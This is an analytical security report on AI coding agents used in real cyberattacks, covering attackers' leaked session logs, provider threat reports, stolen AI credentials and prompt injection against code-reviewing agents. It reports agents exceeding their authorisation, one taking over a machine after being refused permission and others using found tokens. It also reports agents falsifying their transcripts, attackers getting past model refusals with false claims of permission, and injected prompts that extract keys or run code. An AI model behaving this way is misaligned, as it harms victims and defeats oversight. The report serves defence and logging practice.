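Irregular cites two further examples. In February 2026, a coding agent that lacked permission to stop a web server found another way to get full control of the machine. In the other, a model used access tokens it had found, including one it had identified as someone else's. The first example comes from a Reddit post, so it deserves less weight than Anthropic's account. Anthropic's review of flagged Claude Code sessions is stronger evidence that agents exceed their authorization in ordinary use.

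The July incidents are therefore a poor guide to how often a company's agents will attack something and how much damage they would do with safeguards on. They are better evidence of what can happen when safeguards fail or are missing. Agents in ordinary use have already overstepped in smaller ways, often after meeting the same kind of obstacle: a blocked action, a missing permission or a task they couldn't finish. A company can search its own session logs for these obstacles, which are much more common than break-ins.

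## What attackers' own agent logs show

Session logs can also show how criminals use coding agents, but investigators rarely read them because the logs are on the attackers' machines. In 2026, several attackers left their logs where other people could find them.

### An attacker who breached 14 companies

In June 2026, the owner of a server discovered that an intruder was using it to attack other companies. Before cleaning the machine, the owner downloaded the intruder's working folder, which later reached the security researchers at OALABS. According to OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, the folder contained full installations of Claude Code and Codex, more than 1,000 recorded sessions, and files documenting breaches of at least 14 companies.

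The attacker mostly gave short, vague instructions, and Claude Code worked out the details. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports that the agent researched the services each target had exposed, identified likely flaws, wrote code to exploit them, checked that the access worked and collected data and credentials. It then wrote a report on each victim, estimating the value of the stolen data. Codex played a smaller role. According to VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation*, the attacker used it to research the market for stolen access, review reports and investigate suspicious activity on his own servers.

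He was careless as well as inexperienced. He ran the agents on someone else's server, and he once asked Claude to edit his CV, which gave his full name and education. His copy of Claude Code was stolen from a software developer whose server was compromised on 2 February. Two weeks later the whole installation, including the developer's old sessions, was copied to a server the attacker controlled.

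The logs don't show whether he made any money. The agents eventually gave him a list of ways to profit from the data, including extortion and selling access. The lack of any recorded profit is weak evidence that he failed, since he could have negotiated a sale or a ransom without the agents. The logs also omit anything he did by hand on another computer. The figure of 14 counts only his successes, so it can't be used to calculate how often his attacks worked.

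### Cisco Talos's wider collection

Cisco Talos, the threat intelligence group of the networking company Cisco, published a broader study in August of prompt histories and related files from computers running tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The attackers had accidentally exposed this material online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*.

Talos sorted the activity into three categories: using AI to write malicious code, to run criminal operations on a larger scale, and to search for vulnerabilities. The searches were often for "bug bounties", which companies pay to people who report flaws. Some people in this third category had probably done nothing wrong. One kept to the systems listed by a private bounty programme and catalogued more than 40 findings. In other cases, Talos couldn't tell whether the user had a client or had invented one.

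The study rates the skill of several operators and describes what they achieved:

| Project | Operator's skill, as Talos assessed it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for knocking websites offline | Little understanding of programming | Got basic tools and seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs, but had to argue with the model over each repair |
| Bulk email platform | Experienced with email, novice to intermediate as a developer | Sent real messages, but a standard email authentication check failed throughout the recorded period |
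| Theft of credentials from websites | Novice to intermediate developer, intermediate operator | Collected data from 54 targets, from a list of 9,180 |
| Tests of Brazilian websites, possibly with some permission | Junior to intermediate tester, weaker developer | Tried about 1.9 million passwords without a successful login |

The evidence for these cases is uneven. Talos had no conversations from the credential thief, only his tools, their output and his standing instructions to the AI. Talos confirmed from a mining service's records that another operator had been paid for mining cryptocurrency on hijacked computers, but none of his recovered conversations connected AI to the mining tools. For the email platform, the logs show that the AI wrote messages for a later marketing campaign, but not that anyone sent them.

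### How safeguards performed

Across the OALABS sessions, Claude Opus 4.5 produced nine policy blocks and GPT-5.2-Codex produced one. Most of the blocks came when the attacker asked how to make money from the stolen data. By then the agents had broken in and copied the data, so a block could limit further harm to the victims but could not prevent the breach.

The logs don't give a reliable refusal rate, even though they show ten blocks in more than 1,000 sessions. Some sessions had nothing to do with hacking, such as the work on the CV. The ten blocks also apparently leave out ordinary refusals in conversation, since VPNCentral reports that Codex declined several requests, including one to scan live targets. The safeguards may therefore have worked more than ten times, but they didn't stop him from breaching 14 companies.

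Talos also found that a model's objections can come too late. The objections from the model helping the man with the Android TVs grew stronger as his purpose became clear, but it had already given him working tools. In another case, a model refused to look for weaknesses in an app, so the operator switched to an unrestricted model that did the work. That agent then copied a database with more than 1,300 users. In both collections, attackers often got past a model's objections by falsely claiming that they had permission.

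In the Brazilian case, the AI kept to some of its refusals. It would not run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation, or build a page for collecting other people's passwords. But in other sessions, it helped the same operator with attacks on passwords. Such inconsistent refusals may discourage a casual user, but a persistent one can keep trying.

These logs probably make safeguards look weaker than they are, because they come mostly from attackers who kept going. Attackers who give up after a few refusals, or whose accounts are closed on the first day, leave short, dull records that nobody writes up. OALABS also points out that the attacker it studied used models at least a generation behind the best available, which may have made the models more likely to help.

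Newer cases suggest that the problem has continued. The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026) describes an operation, active since at least July, whose operator also got around refusals. Researchers at the security company SOCRadar found the operation through another exposed folder.

An editor's note in the OALABS report opposes stricter refusals because they hinder legitimate security work. Nick Biasini of Talos recognises that problem, but told Axios that he had hoped for a little more protection. He advises companies to build their own protections and not to trust the model's. That seems right however the makers adjust their safeguards, because a company can't control the settings of a tool that an attacker uses against it.

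### The dispute over skill

Talos concludes that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what they can achieve with AI. Beginners produced tools that technically worked but had limited functions, and couldn't improve them. Experts built effective attack platforms or automated the search for unknown flaws. However, OALABS saw a man with little apparent skill break into at least 14 companies.

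The two findings mostly concern different questions. Talos compares how much different people get out of AI, while the OALABS case shows that one beginner got enough out of it to break in. This disproves the idea that an attacker must be skilled, but it doesn't show that skill makes no difference. An expert with the same agents might have breached far more companies or avoided leaving his name in the logs.

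The type of work matters too. The OALABS attacker mainly exploited publicly known flaws that system owners hadn't fixed. The agent could do this with little help from its user, as in RAND's retest. Several of Talos's weaker operators were trying to build a product and keep it running, which is harder. In the bulk email case, the AI spent much of its time fixing problems its own earlier changes had caused, and someone who can't read the code has no good way to break that cycle.

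An attacker's skill is also hard to judge from a log, because short, vague requests may come from a beginner who doesn't know what to ask for or from an expert who has learned that the agent doesn't need more. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who set out his preferred methods in fewer than 100 characters. His agents then tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and succeeded at more than 100 companies, at an estimated cost of about $50 each. Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge, who watched the campaign through an exposed AI platform, thought some of the techniques were well beyond a beginner. But the agents came up with those techniques, so they are weak evidence of the hacker's own skill.

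Anthropic's September threat report (2026) also concluded that the sophistication of an operation no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. This weakens the assessments in both studies. Researchers have to infer skill from other clues, such as the questions users ask or the mistakes they make in hiding their activity, but a competent hacker can make careless mistakes too.

Both collections also come from attackers who exposed their own files. Careful attackers are mostly missing, so the samples probably overrepresent beginners. They are not good evidence that most criminals who use AI are unskilled. But organised operators sometimes expose their files too. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* covers an exposed server whose operator used Claude Code in a campaign that compromised more than 900 organisations.

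The OALABS case also can't show how often beginners succeed. OALABS learned of its attacker because he had broken into a server and was using it to attack other companies. A beginner whose agent never got into anything would probably not have been noticed. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, similarly cautions that its 289 reported attacks are only those that somebody noticed and wrote up. It lists only one independent publisher for 201 of them.

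The most plausible reading is that agents have made skill much less important for breaking into poorly maintained systems, but that skill still matters for larger or longer operations and for staying hidden. Neither study can establish this. To test it, researchers would have to give beginners and experts the same agent and the same targets, and track what they do after the break-in as well. The OALABS case already gives companies a reason not to put off fixing a published flaw on the assumption that only an expert could exploit it.

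### What session logs add to endpoint data

EDR on the server in the OALABS case might have recorded the scanning, the new files and the outgoing connections. The session logs also contained the attacker's goals, the agents' reasoning and the requests that the safeguards had blocked. OALABS could see the installation pass from the developer to the attacker by putting the sessions in date order, whereas process records would have shown the same program running throughout.

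Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, studied the traces left by OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. They had it carry out a series of actions on a test machine and compared copies of the disk from before and after each one. Session transcripts were the richest source of evidence because they combined the conversation, the reasoning and the tool calls. Gruber and Hilgert argue that an investigator has to establish both what the agent did and what the user requested, knew or intended. In an ordinary investigation, the person who ran a command usually meant to run it, but an agent's user may never have seen the command.

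The original log is worth keeping because a model may choose different tools when it gets the same request again. An investigator therefore can't count on repeating the request to find out what happened the first time.

Session logs also have gaps. *AgentLoupe* (2026), a research system for tracing agents' actions, was designed for cases in which an agent schedules a program that later opens a network connection. The agent's log may record the scheduling, and the operating system may record the connection, but neither record links the two. AgentSight can't link them either, because it follows the processes an agent starts, and the scheduled program doesn't run as one of them. An investigator therefore needs both the agent's log and the operating system's records, with synchronized clocks.

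A log also preserves the agent's mistakes. AI built an email platform for Talos's bulk mailer, and the platform's statistics were often so implausible that the operator himself questioned them. If an agent writes that it has broken into a server or deleted a file, an investigator should check the server. A log also can't settle whether the agent should have had access, as the software company Hyrax points out in *Anthropic's Compliance API Logs Claude Code Sessions, Half a Story* (2026). To find out, a company has to compare the log with its own records of who may use what.

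These logs would not have helped the 14 victims much during the attack, because the attacker had them. A company's own session logs are useful when the agent involved is its own, for example when an employee misuses it or an intruder takes it over. This happened to the developer whose Claude Code was stolen, and his logs recorded the theft.

### Keeping and protecting the logs

In an interview for IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, Biasini advises companies to keep an inventory of their agents and to capture both prompts and responses. The OALABS case suggests keeping these records for months. The developer's server was compromised in February and the logs surfaced in June, so a company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the earliest ones. The server's owner also copied the agent's files before cleaning the machine, a step that incident responders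 can easily forget under pressure.

An intruder can alter a log that stays on the laptop. *Lab Notes* (2026), a practitioner's blog post about Claude Code, therefore recommends sending logs to a protected destination and alerting the SOC, the team that reviews security alerts, if someone deletes or alters them in bulk. Collecting Claude Code logs this way has become easier since 11 August, when, Hyrax reports, Anthropic began offering customers a way to retrieve full transcripts of the sessions on their developers' machines.

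The agent itself may tamper with its own logs, as when OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their transcripts. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) notes that most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious add-on can overwrite. It proposes storage that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones, which operating systems already offer for their own logs.

Protecting old log entries from changes doesn't help if the record was false or incomplete from the start. One common protection is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a mathematical fingerprint of the one before. Changing an entry later breaks the chain, but an event that nobody recorded leaves no break. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into agents' records. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's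 own harness detected none of them, while a log kept outside the harness detected all 28.

An outside log may have less context, however. Li and colleagues considered monitoring agents at a gateway, a checkpoint between the agent and its tools, but the tool calls that pass through it don't include the user's request or the model's reasoning, so their system at Uber reads the agents' own files. A company with both logs can use the outside log to check whether the agent's log is complete, and the agent's log to find out why the agent acted.

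Collecting every developer's agent session files in one archive creates a new target for attackers. *Blacklight* (Kramer, 2026) shows that these files can reveal passwords, a person's projects and the internal systems they use. Attackers already look for browser profiles and command histories on the machines they break into, and security teams watch those more closely than agents' files. The company therefore has to restrict who can read the archive, remove credentials where it can and replace any that turn up. Prompts can also contain personal matters, as the attacker's CV shows, so staff should know that someone may read them.

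*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers of agents build logging that captures tool calls, results and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. It recommends that organisations using the agents protect the logs against tampering and set up alerts. Buyers depend on what the developer chose to record, so this is worth checking before buying.

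AI models' safeguards can also block defenders from analysing attack logs. OALABS had so many sessions to read that it used Claude to write an analysis tool, but Claude's safeguards blocked some of the work because the material concerned attacks. Cisco Talos reports that Hugging Face had a similar problem during the July breach, when its main cloud model refused to analyse the company's forensic data. A security team that plans to use AI in an investigation should check beforehand whether its model will analyse attack logs, and have another model ready if it won't.

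## What Anthropic could see of attacks run through Claude

OALABS and Talos could read attackers' session logs only because the attackers had left them exposed. A company that runs a model doesn't depend on such mistakes, because its customers have to send it their requests. Anthropic has published several accounts of attacks it found this way. The best known describes an espionage campaign from September 2025.

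### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

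The group had built a framework that ran many instances of Claude Code and connected them to ordinary security tools, most of them open source. The framework divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the operators claimed to be doing defensive testing for a security firm.

A person started each attack by choosing a target. Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them and reported back. Once a person approved, it broke in, collected credentials, tried them on other machines and searched databases for valuable information. It also kept detailed notes, so another operator could take over. People decided when to move from reconnaissance to exploitation, whether to use stolen credentials to go further, and which data to take. In a shorter announcement,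 Anthropic says people made perhaps four to six such decisions per campaign.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It inferred this from the volume and pace of requests, which peaked at several per second, but it doesn't explain what it counted as a unit of work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. The human share of the time was probably below 10%.

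The estimate also seems to leave out the work of building the framework. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people built it and that this was the hardest part. He thinks the operation would otherwise have needed a team of about ten. The campaign is therefore good evidence that a skilled group can do more with an agent, but weaker evidence that an unskilled group could have done the same in 2025.

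### Claude's errors and the missing evidence

Claude often overstated what it had found. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, which used up some of the time they had saved.

In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, the computer scientist Toby Murray (2025) suggests that these errors may explain why so few of the attacks succeeded. That is possible, but Anthropic gives no success rate for human attackers against the same targets, so it's unclear whether a handful of successes out of 30 is low.

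Murray also criticises the lack of indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's computers and the tools used, that organisations can search for in their own records. Without them, a company couldn't check whether it was among the victims. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont made the same complaint and noted that defenders could already detect the techniques Anthropic described. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and research labs that had information-sharing agreements with it.

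Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, welcomed the disclosure but said it was still unclear which tasks AI had accelerated and which ordinary tools could have done just as well. Others doubted the claim of autonomy. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor quoted by Live Science, described the operation as "a hybrid model" under human direction. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group said in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* that he refused to believe attackers could get results from these models that nobody else could.

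Tentler's objection looks weak now that OALABS has recovered logs of a much less skilled attacker getting similar work out of Claude Code. Easterly's has held up better. Anthropic published more detail in June 2026 in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which describes how Claude got from a public web server into a victim's internal cloud systems, collected keys there and prepared tens of thousands of records for theft. A person directed the final download. The added detail makes the account of Claude's role more convincing, but outsiders still can't examine the prompts or count the failures.

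Mitrokotsa's description fits Anthropic's own evidence better than the announcement's phrase "without substantial human intervention", because a few minutes of human work can be substantial if it determines whether the attack goes ahead.

### Malware that agents rebuilt after detection

Much security software relies partly on signatures, which are fixed patterns that identify known malware. A signature might be a file's digital fingerprint or a distinctive piece of code. Signatures protect customers directly, and they also force attackers to rebuild a tool each time defenders learn to recognise it.

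Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a Russian espionage group that automated this rebuilding. Anthropic calls the group GTG-20006 and links it to Midnight Blizzard, which the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It stole the mailboxes of at least two drone component makers, and more than 300,000 national identity records from North Africa.

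AI agents monitored whether security products had flagged the group's malware. If one had, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until nothing detected it, then placed the new version on a temporary server for use in live attacks. The human operator intervened mostly to adjust the agents' instructions when a workflow needed refining.

Microsoft (2026) described part of the same campaign from the victims' side in July. The attackers had tampered with guest Wi-Fi at hotels and similar venues, so that travellers who connected saw fake software updates containing malware. Microsoft saw the group rapidly change one of its programs. Comments in the code of another tool named Microsoft detection signatures and explained how the code avoided them. Microsoft thought the style of the comments suggested that AI had helped write the tool. The two accounts support each other, although they aren't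 fully independent, because Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for help with its investigation.

Anthropic concludes that attackers can now, "at least in theory", get past detections faster than defenders can create them. The caution is appropriate, because Anthropic doesn't report how long a rebuild took or how often the new version worked. Signatures still stop attackers who don't update their tools, but a new signature now protects against a group like this one for less time. A company that finds no known malware on a laptop also has less reason to think the laptop is clean.

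Malware's behaviour is harder to change than its code. A rebuilt program still has to start when the computer starts, collect passwords and contact its operators, and EDR can look for those actions. But some of the group's malware was also designed to avoid Microsoft's behavioural detection, and some stopped the victim's computer from receiving new signatures.

In other attacks, the group tricked people into approving its login on a genuine Microsoft page. This step needs no malware, so signatures have no file to match, and the evidence is in the sign-in records. The rebuilding process also depends on the attackers learning that a product has detected them. They can easily learn this by testing against a commercial product, but probably not from an alert that only the victim's SOC can see.

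Attackers other than state-sponsored groups also use AI to avoid signature-based detection. Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Nearly 65% had used Claude to disguise code or files, and about 55% had asked for help bypassing or disabling security tools.

### Standing workflows in Changsha

Another case in the September report concerns Chinese-speaking operators who probably live in Changsha, Hunan. Two were computing undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a Chinese security company. Anthropic calls the group GTG-10007 and describes its work as espionage, but doesn't say that a government directed it.

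The group targeted about 50 organisations. It took student data from an education technology company, gained access to a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency. The case stands out because much of the work continued while the operators were away. Their agents saved target lists, stolen credentials and instructions between sessions, so a later session could resume where an earlier one had stopped.

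Several workflows ran in parallel:

| Workflow | What the agents did | Why a signature may not help |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability research | Examined security products and network devices, wrote exploits and tested them on the group's own copies | Nobody else has seen the flaw or the exploit |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped exposed systems and used each round's findings to choose more targets | Blocking one attempt doesn't end the search |
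| Collection | Thirteen scheduled agents downloaded public material, including from US military websites | Visits to public pages involve no malware |

Anthropic says the vulnerability research produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in one month, but it doesn't say how many the group confirmed. The operators did validate several flaws in a major security product in their own lab. The list of targets may also overstate the reach of the group's attacks. Anthropic says the hands-on intrusions were all against victims in China, so much of the activity outside China was presumably reconnaissance or automated attempts.

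The Changsha group creates a different problem for signatures from the Russian group, which changed malware that defenders already knew. The Changsha group looked for flaws that had no signature yet, including some in the products that companies buy to detect intruders. A company can't rely on a compromised security device to report its own compromise, so it needs records from other systems, such as the servers behind that device.

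### What a provider can see and a victim can't

Anthropic could see requests concerning all 30 organisations targeted in 2025, while each organisation could see only the activity that reached its own network. Anthropic could also see the preparation for the attacks, the stolen data Claude was sorting and the notes Claude kept.

Anthropic could also compare accounts. Logan Graham, who leads its Frontier Red Team, testified about the campaign in December 2025 at a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). He said the attackers had spread the work over many accounts, so each one handled parts that seemed harmless. Linder and colleagues acknowledged that judging requests one at a time has this weakness. A provider can partly correct for it by linking accounts and examining their combined activity.

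The combined records also helped Anthropic identify the group. The operators kept Chinese office hours, took lunch breaks and stopped for public holidays. These habits are only suggestive, since an attacker could imitate them, but Anthropic also relied on the group's network infrastructure and choice of targets. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* describes the group more cautiously as having a "likely China nexus".

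The planning and the writing of exploits took place inside Anthropic's systems, where the victims' security teams could not have seen them. In *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, Rob Lee of the security training organisation SANS says this of all the opening stages, including reconnaissance. That goes too far, because Claude scanned the targets' networks, and those scans could have left records there. But a scan looks much like the background probing that any company receives, whereas the provider might also see the request that explains it.

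A provider still has to decide which accounts to investigate first. Guru and colleagues scored each banned account from 0 to 100, with up to 35 points for the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model and its interface could contribute to the harm, and up to 30 for the actual or possible impact. GTG-1002 scored 100, although it used 30 of the techniques in MITRE's catalogue and several low-risk users had used more. It stood out because it had connected the techniques into an attack that Claude could carry out with little supervision.

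Anthropic is therefore developing ways to detect long sequences of autonomous actions. The score is useful for setting priorities, but it isn't an independent measure of harm, because Anthropic designed it and Claude grades the user's skill.

### What Anthropic did

Anthropic detected the 2025 campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. It was using classifiers and YARA rules, a kind of signature that matches specified patterns, but Graham didn't say which of them detected the campaign. Investigators then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation and banning accounts as they found them, so some accounts may have stayed active for more than three weeks.

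Anthropic notified affected organisations "as appropriate", worked with authorities and passed technical indicators to partners, including other AI labs. It also improved its classifiers and began building an early detection system for autonomous attacks. Its most capable models now block some requests in real time, such as those for developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. This can prevent harm rather than only limit it, as a ban after an investigation does.

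In 2026, Anthropic banned accounts linked to the Changsha group and added monitoring for related activity. It also published indicators of compromise for some of its cases, including the Russian group, which partly answers the earlier criticism. The indicators for the Russian group may soon be out of date because the group rebuilt its tools and used disposable servers, but they are still worth searching for in old records because they could reveal a past break-in.

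### Speed, scale and depth

The September report assesses how much AI helped attackers in terms of speed, scale and depth. Anthropic gives no formula and doesn't define the three measures precisely, but its cases suggest what each one means.

| Measure | What AI changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | How quickly an attacker completes or repeats a step | The Russian group's agents rebuilt malware after detection |
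| Scale | How many targets or tasks an attacker can handle at once | The Changsha group ran parallel workflows against about 50 organisations |
| Depth | How far an attacker gets into a target or a technical problem | The Russian group spent several days analysing stolen drone software and recovered the product's design, parts list and suppliers |

Separating speed, scale and depth is useful because they call for different defences. Faster attacks leave less time to respond, while larger-scale attacks may reach small companies that were previously not worth attacking. With greater depth, a theft can reveal more than the stolen files seem to contain.

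Measuring uplift directly would require knowing what the same people could have done without Claude, and none of the examples shows this. RAND's trial had a comparison group, but Anthropic has only its investigators' judgement, such as Klein's estimate of a ten-person team. A well-funded Russian intelligence service could presumably have analysed the drone software without Claude, though perhaps more slowly. The students in Changsha may have gained more, but Anthropic doesn't estimate how much.

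High autonomy doesn't necessarily mean high uplift or serious harm. Anthropic notes that people directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins in its report.

### Attacks the provider misses

Anthropic says its published cases "aren't typical misuse". It chose them because they were notable or new, so they can't show how common such operations are. The June study is also selective, as its 832 accounts include only those with enough detail to classify. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

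Anthropic's account can't include attackers it never noticed. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. That is encouraging, but the same safeguards may have failed to detect some misuse. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how readers see its models and monitoring, and few outsiders can check its account.

In all three espionage cases, the attackers had stolen data or entered systems before Anthropic stopped them. A company can't rely on the provider's monitoring for its first warning, especially since the provider may not know whom to contact or may take days to confirm what happened. An attacker using stolen AI keys can also make the activity appear to come from an innocent customer.

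Banning an account stops an attacker only if they still need the provider. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes a consultant in Mali who used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on models on local computers, so it kept working after Anthropic closed his account.

Attackers can also avoid the provider from the start. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in 2025, when it could have built something in-house that no American company could watch. She suspected the group wanted to be seen. Graham thought the group used Claude because American models were the best available. That advantage has since narrowed, as AISI's results for Kimi K3.1 Pro show. A group that runs such a model on its own hardware sends no requests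 to a provider, so its targets have to detect the attack from their own records.

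## When the credentials of AI tools are stolen or turned against their owner

An attacker who wants to use a leading commercial model without opening an account can use someone else's account. Programs usually connect to a model with an API key, a string of characters that identifies the customer to charge. Anyone who copies the key can send requests at that customer's expense. An agent may also hold keys to code repositories, databases or cloud services, and an attacker who hijacks the agent can use those keys without seeing them.

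### The evaluation sandbox

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal actor that first attacked hotel booking and financial technology platforms. It stole about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it, through extortion or a sale. It then began attacking AI companies.

One of them, an AI vendor that Anthropic doesn't name, ran automated evaluations in a sandbox that held credentials, including the vendor's production API keys for several AI providers. The attacker used prompt injection to extract these credentials. The sandbox's isolation may have protected the vendor's other systems, but it couldn't protect keys stored inside it.

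An evaluation has to send requests to a model, so the vendor presumably needed a key there. But a separate key with a small spending limit would probably have been enough, and losing it would have mattered much less.

The attacker took the vendor's production keys first. Its tools then switched automatically from the attacker's own keys to the vendor's, in effect charging the vendor's account for further attacks on the vendor and for attacks on unrelated targets.

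A follow-up campaign from the same infrastructure targeted about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The attacker had found one approach that worked and repeated it with small changes for each company. Anthropic doesn't say how many of these attacks succeeded, so the campaign mainly shows how quickly an attacker can target many companies.

The attacker's stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen routes, and all failed. Anthropic says the attacker never got into the company's systems and that all the stolen keys belonged to customers. The choice of targets still made sense, because some evaluators and other partners can use models that the public can't. Stealing credentials from one of these companies could give an attacker access to those models, as well as to the company's money and data.

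Anthropic saw several other attackers use prompt injection to steal production keys from services built with LiteLLM, software that passes requests to different companies' models.

### Loot, computing power and cover

Anthropic describes stolen AI credentials as loot, computing power and cover at once. There is a ready market for them. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes "transfer stations", grey-market services that sell access to leading models at a fraction of the official price. Their operators would lose money if they bought access at full price, so many use stolen keys. In cases that Unit 42 investigated, attackers connected exposed credentials to a transfer station within minutes and ran up nearly $1 million in charges before the victim stopped them.

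Losses can grow this large because many providers don't cap usage and bill only at the end of each period. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* mentions an AI testing organisation that lost $600,000 in credits after someone stole one API key, and a software architect who received an unexpected $25,000 bill. Shivam (2026), in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, describes a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which an attacker made nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes.

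Criminals can often collect AI credentials along with everything else on an infected computer. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* examines data from 5,871 infected machines that someone released on the messaging service Telegram in August. The data included thousands of working session tokens for major technology and AI companies, and dozens of valid API keys. Palo Alto Networks, Okta and CrowdStrike sell protection against this kind of theft and have a reason to publicise the worst cases, so these figures are a poor guide to typical losses.

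GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, sold what it claimed was cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. The software it gave customers also stole their Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers. In a similar scheme, criminals distributed malware disguised as tools such as Claude Code. The malware collected every credential on the victim's machine, and if the victim replaced a stolen key, it could take the new one too. A company therefore has to remove the malware before it puts new keys on the computer.

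Other criminals use stolen keys to run attacks. ShinyHunters is a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it, and Anthropic tracks several suspected affiliates as GTG-50014. These attackers stole AI keys during their break-ins and switched to using them for their own work. Over about three weeks of using one key, they broke into a French retail chain and probed an identity service. Anthropic says the attackers took a target's AI keys from its software suppliers, so a company can lose a key without anyone entering its own network.

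The clearest example of an attacker using stolen keys as cover is GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist who targeted European political parties, media organisations and think tanks in spring 2026. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist's software searched public software packages for exposed keys, checked which ones worked and switched between them, so that its requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. The hacktivist got into at least 14 of 42 targets and stole an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of data, including records of party donors and members. Some of the stolen data ended up in a service for looking up people affiliated with the targeted political movement.

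A provider that investigates requests made with a stolen key will first see the name of an innocent customer. If it disables the key, it may also cut off that customer's own service. Using a stolen key doesn't guarantee that an attack goes undetected, since Anthropic identified this campaign, but it can delay an investigation and leave the key's owner to explain requests they didn't make.

It is hard to resell a stolen key and also use it to disguise an attack for long, because reselling it to many people causes a jump in usage that a spending alert can catch. An attacker who sends a modest number of requests may never trigger an alert. Normal spending is therefore weak evidence that nobody has stolen a key, and a company also has to check where the requests come from and whether they resemble its own work.

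### Agents that review untrusted code

An attacker can also hijack an agent that holds credentials. Companies have begun asking agents to check open-source code for security flaws before using it, which requires the agents to read files written by strangers. In July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, demonstrated a prompt injection attack that made an agent run the attacker's code on the user's computer during such a review.

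The AI Now Institute reports that the attack worked on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on Codex with GPT-5.5. Both tools ran in their standard configuration, with Claude Code in auto mode and Codex in its equivalent. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, the attack's code ran without alerting the user. Such code can usually read the user's keys and saved sessions, so a successful hijack can also lead to credential theft.

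AI Now's attack was a proof of concept, which shows that an attack is possible but not how often it would succeed. It doesn't contradict Trajectory Labs' better results for auto mode, because AI Now designed a new attack for a particular task. The result matters to more people than it did in July because auto mode has since become the default on several plans.

Like David C, AI Now traces the problem to models' inability to separate instructions from data, and it concludes that no model update can fix this. It advises against using any agent that reads untrusted material and can also run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems. It advises against using any agents in cyber defence, national security and critical infrastructure. It doesn't consider human approval a sufficient safeguard, because people under time pressure tend to approve too much. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers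 supports that last point.

Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI agrees that the weakness lies in how models handle language, but he disputes the broader conclusion. He told Infosecurity Magazine that the danger comes from a common but flawed arrangement, in which one process reads untrusted data, runs commands and has access to sensitive systems, with only a classifier to prevent misuse. He recommends separating these powers. His recommendation fits the demonstration better than a general ban, because the demonstration targeted this arrangement. A company could have an agent review outside code on a disposable machine that holds no credentials, where a hijack would do much less damage. But many developers use agents because one tool can read, run and deploy code, and separating those jobs makes the agent less convenient.

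### How often hijacking works

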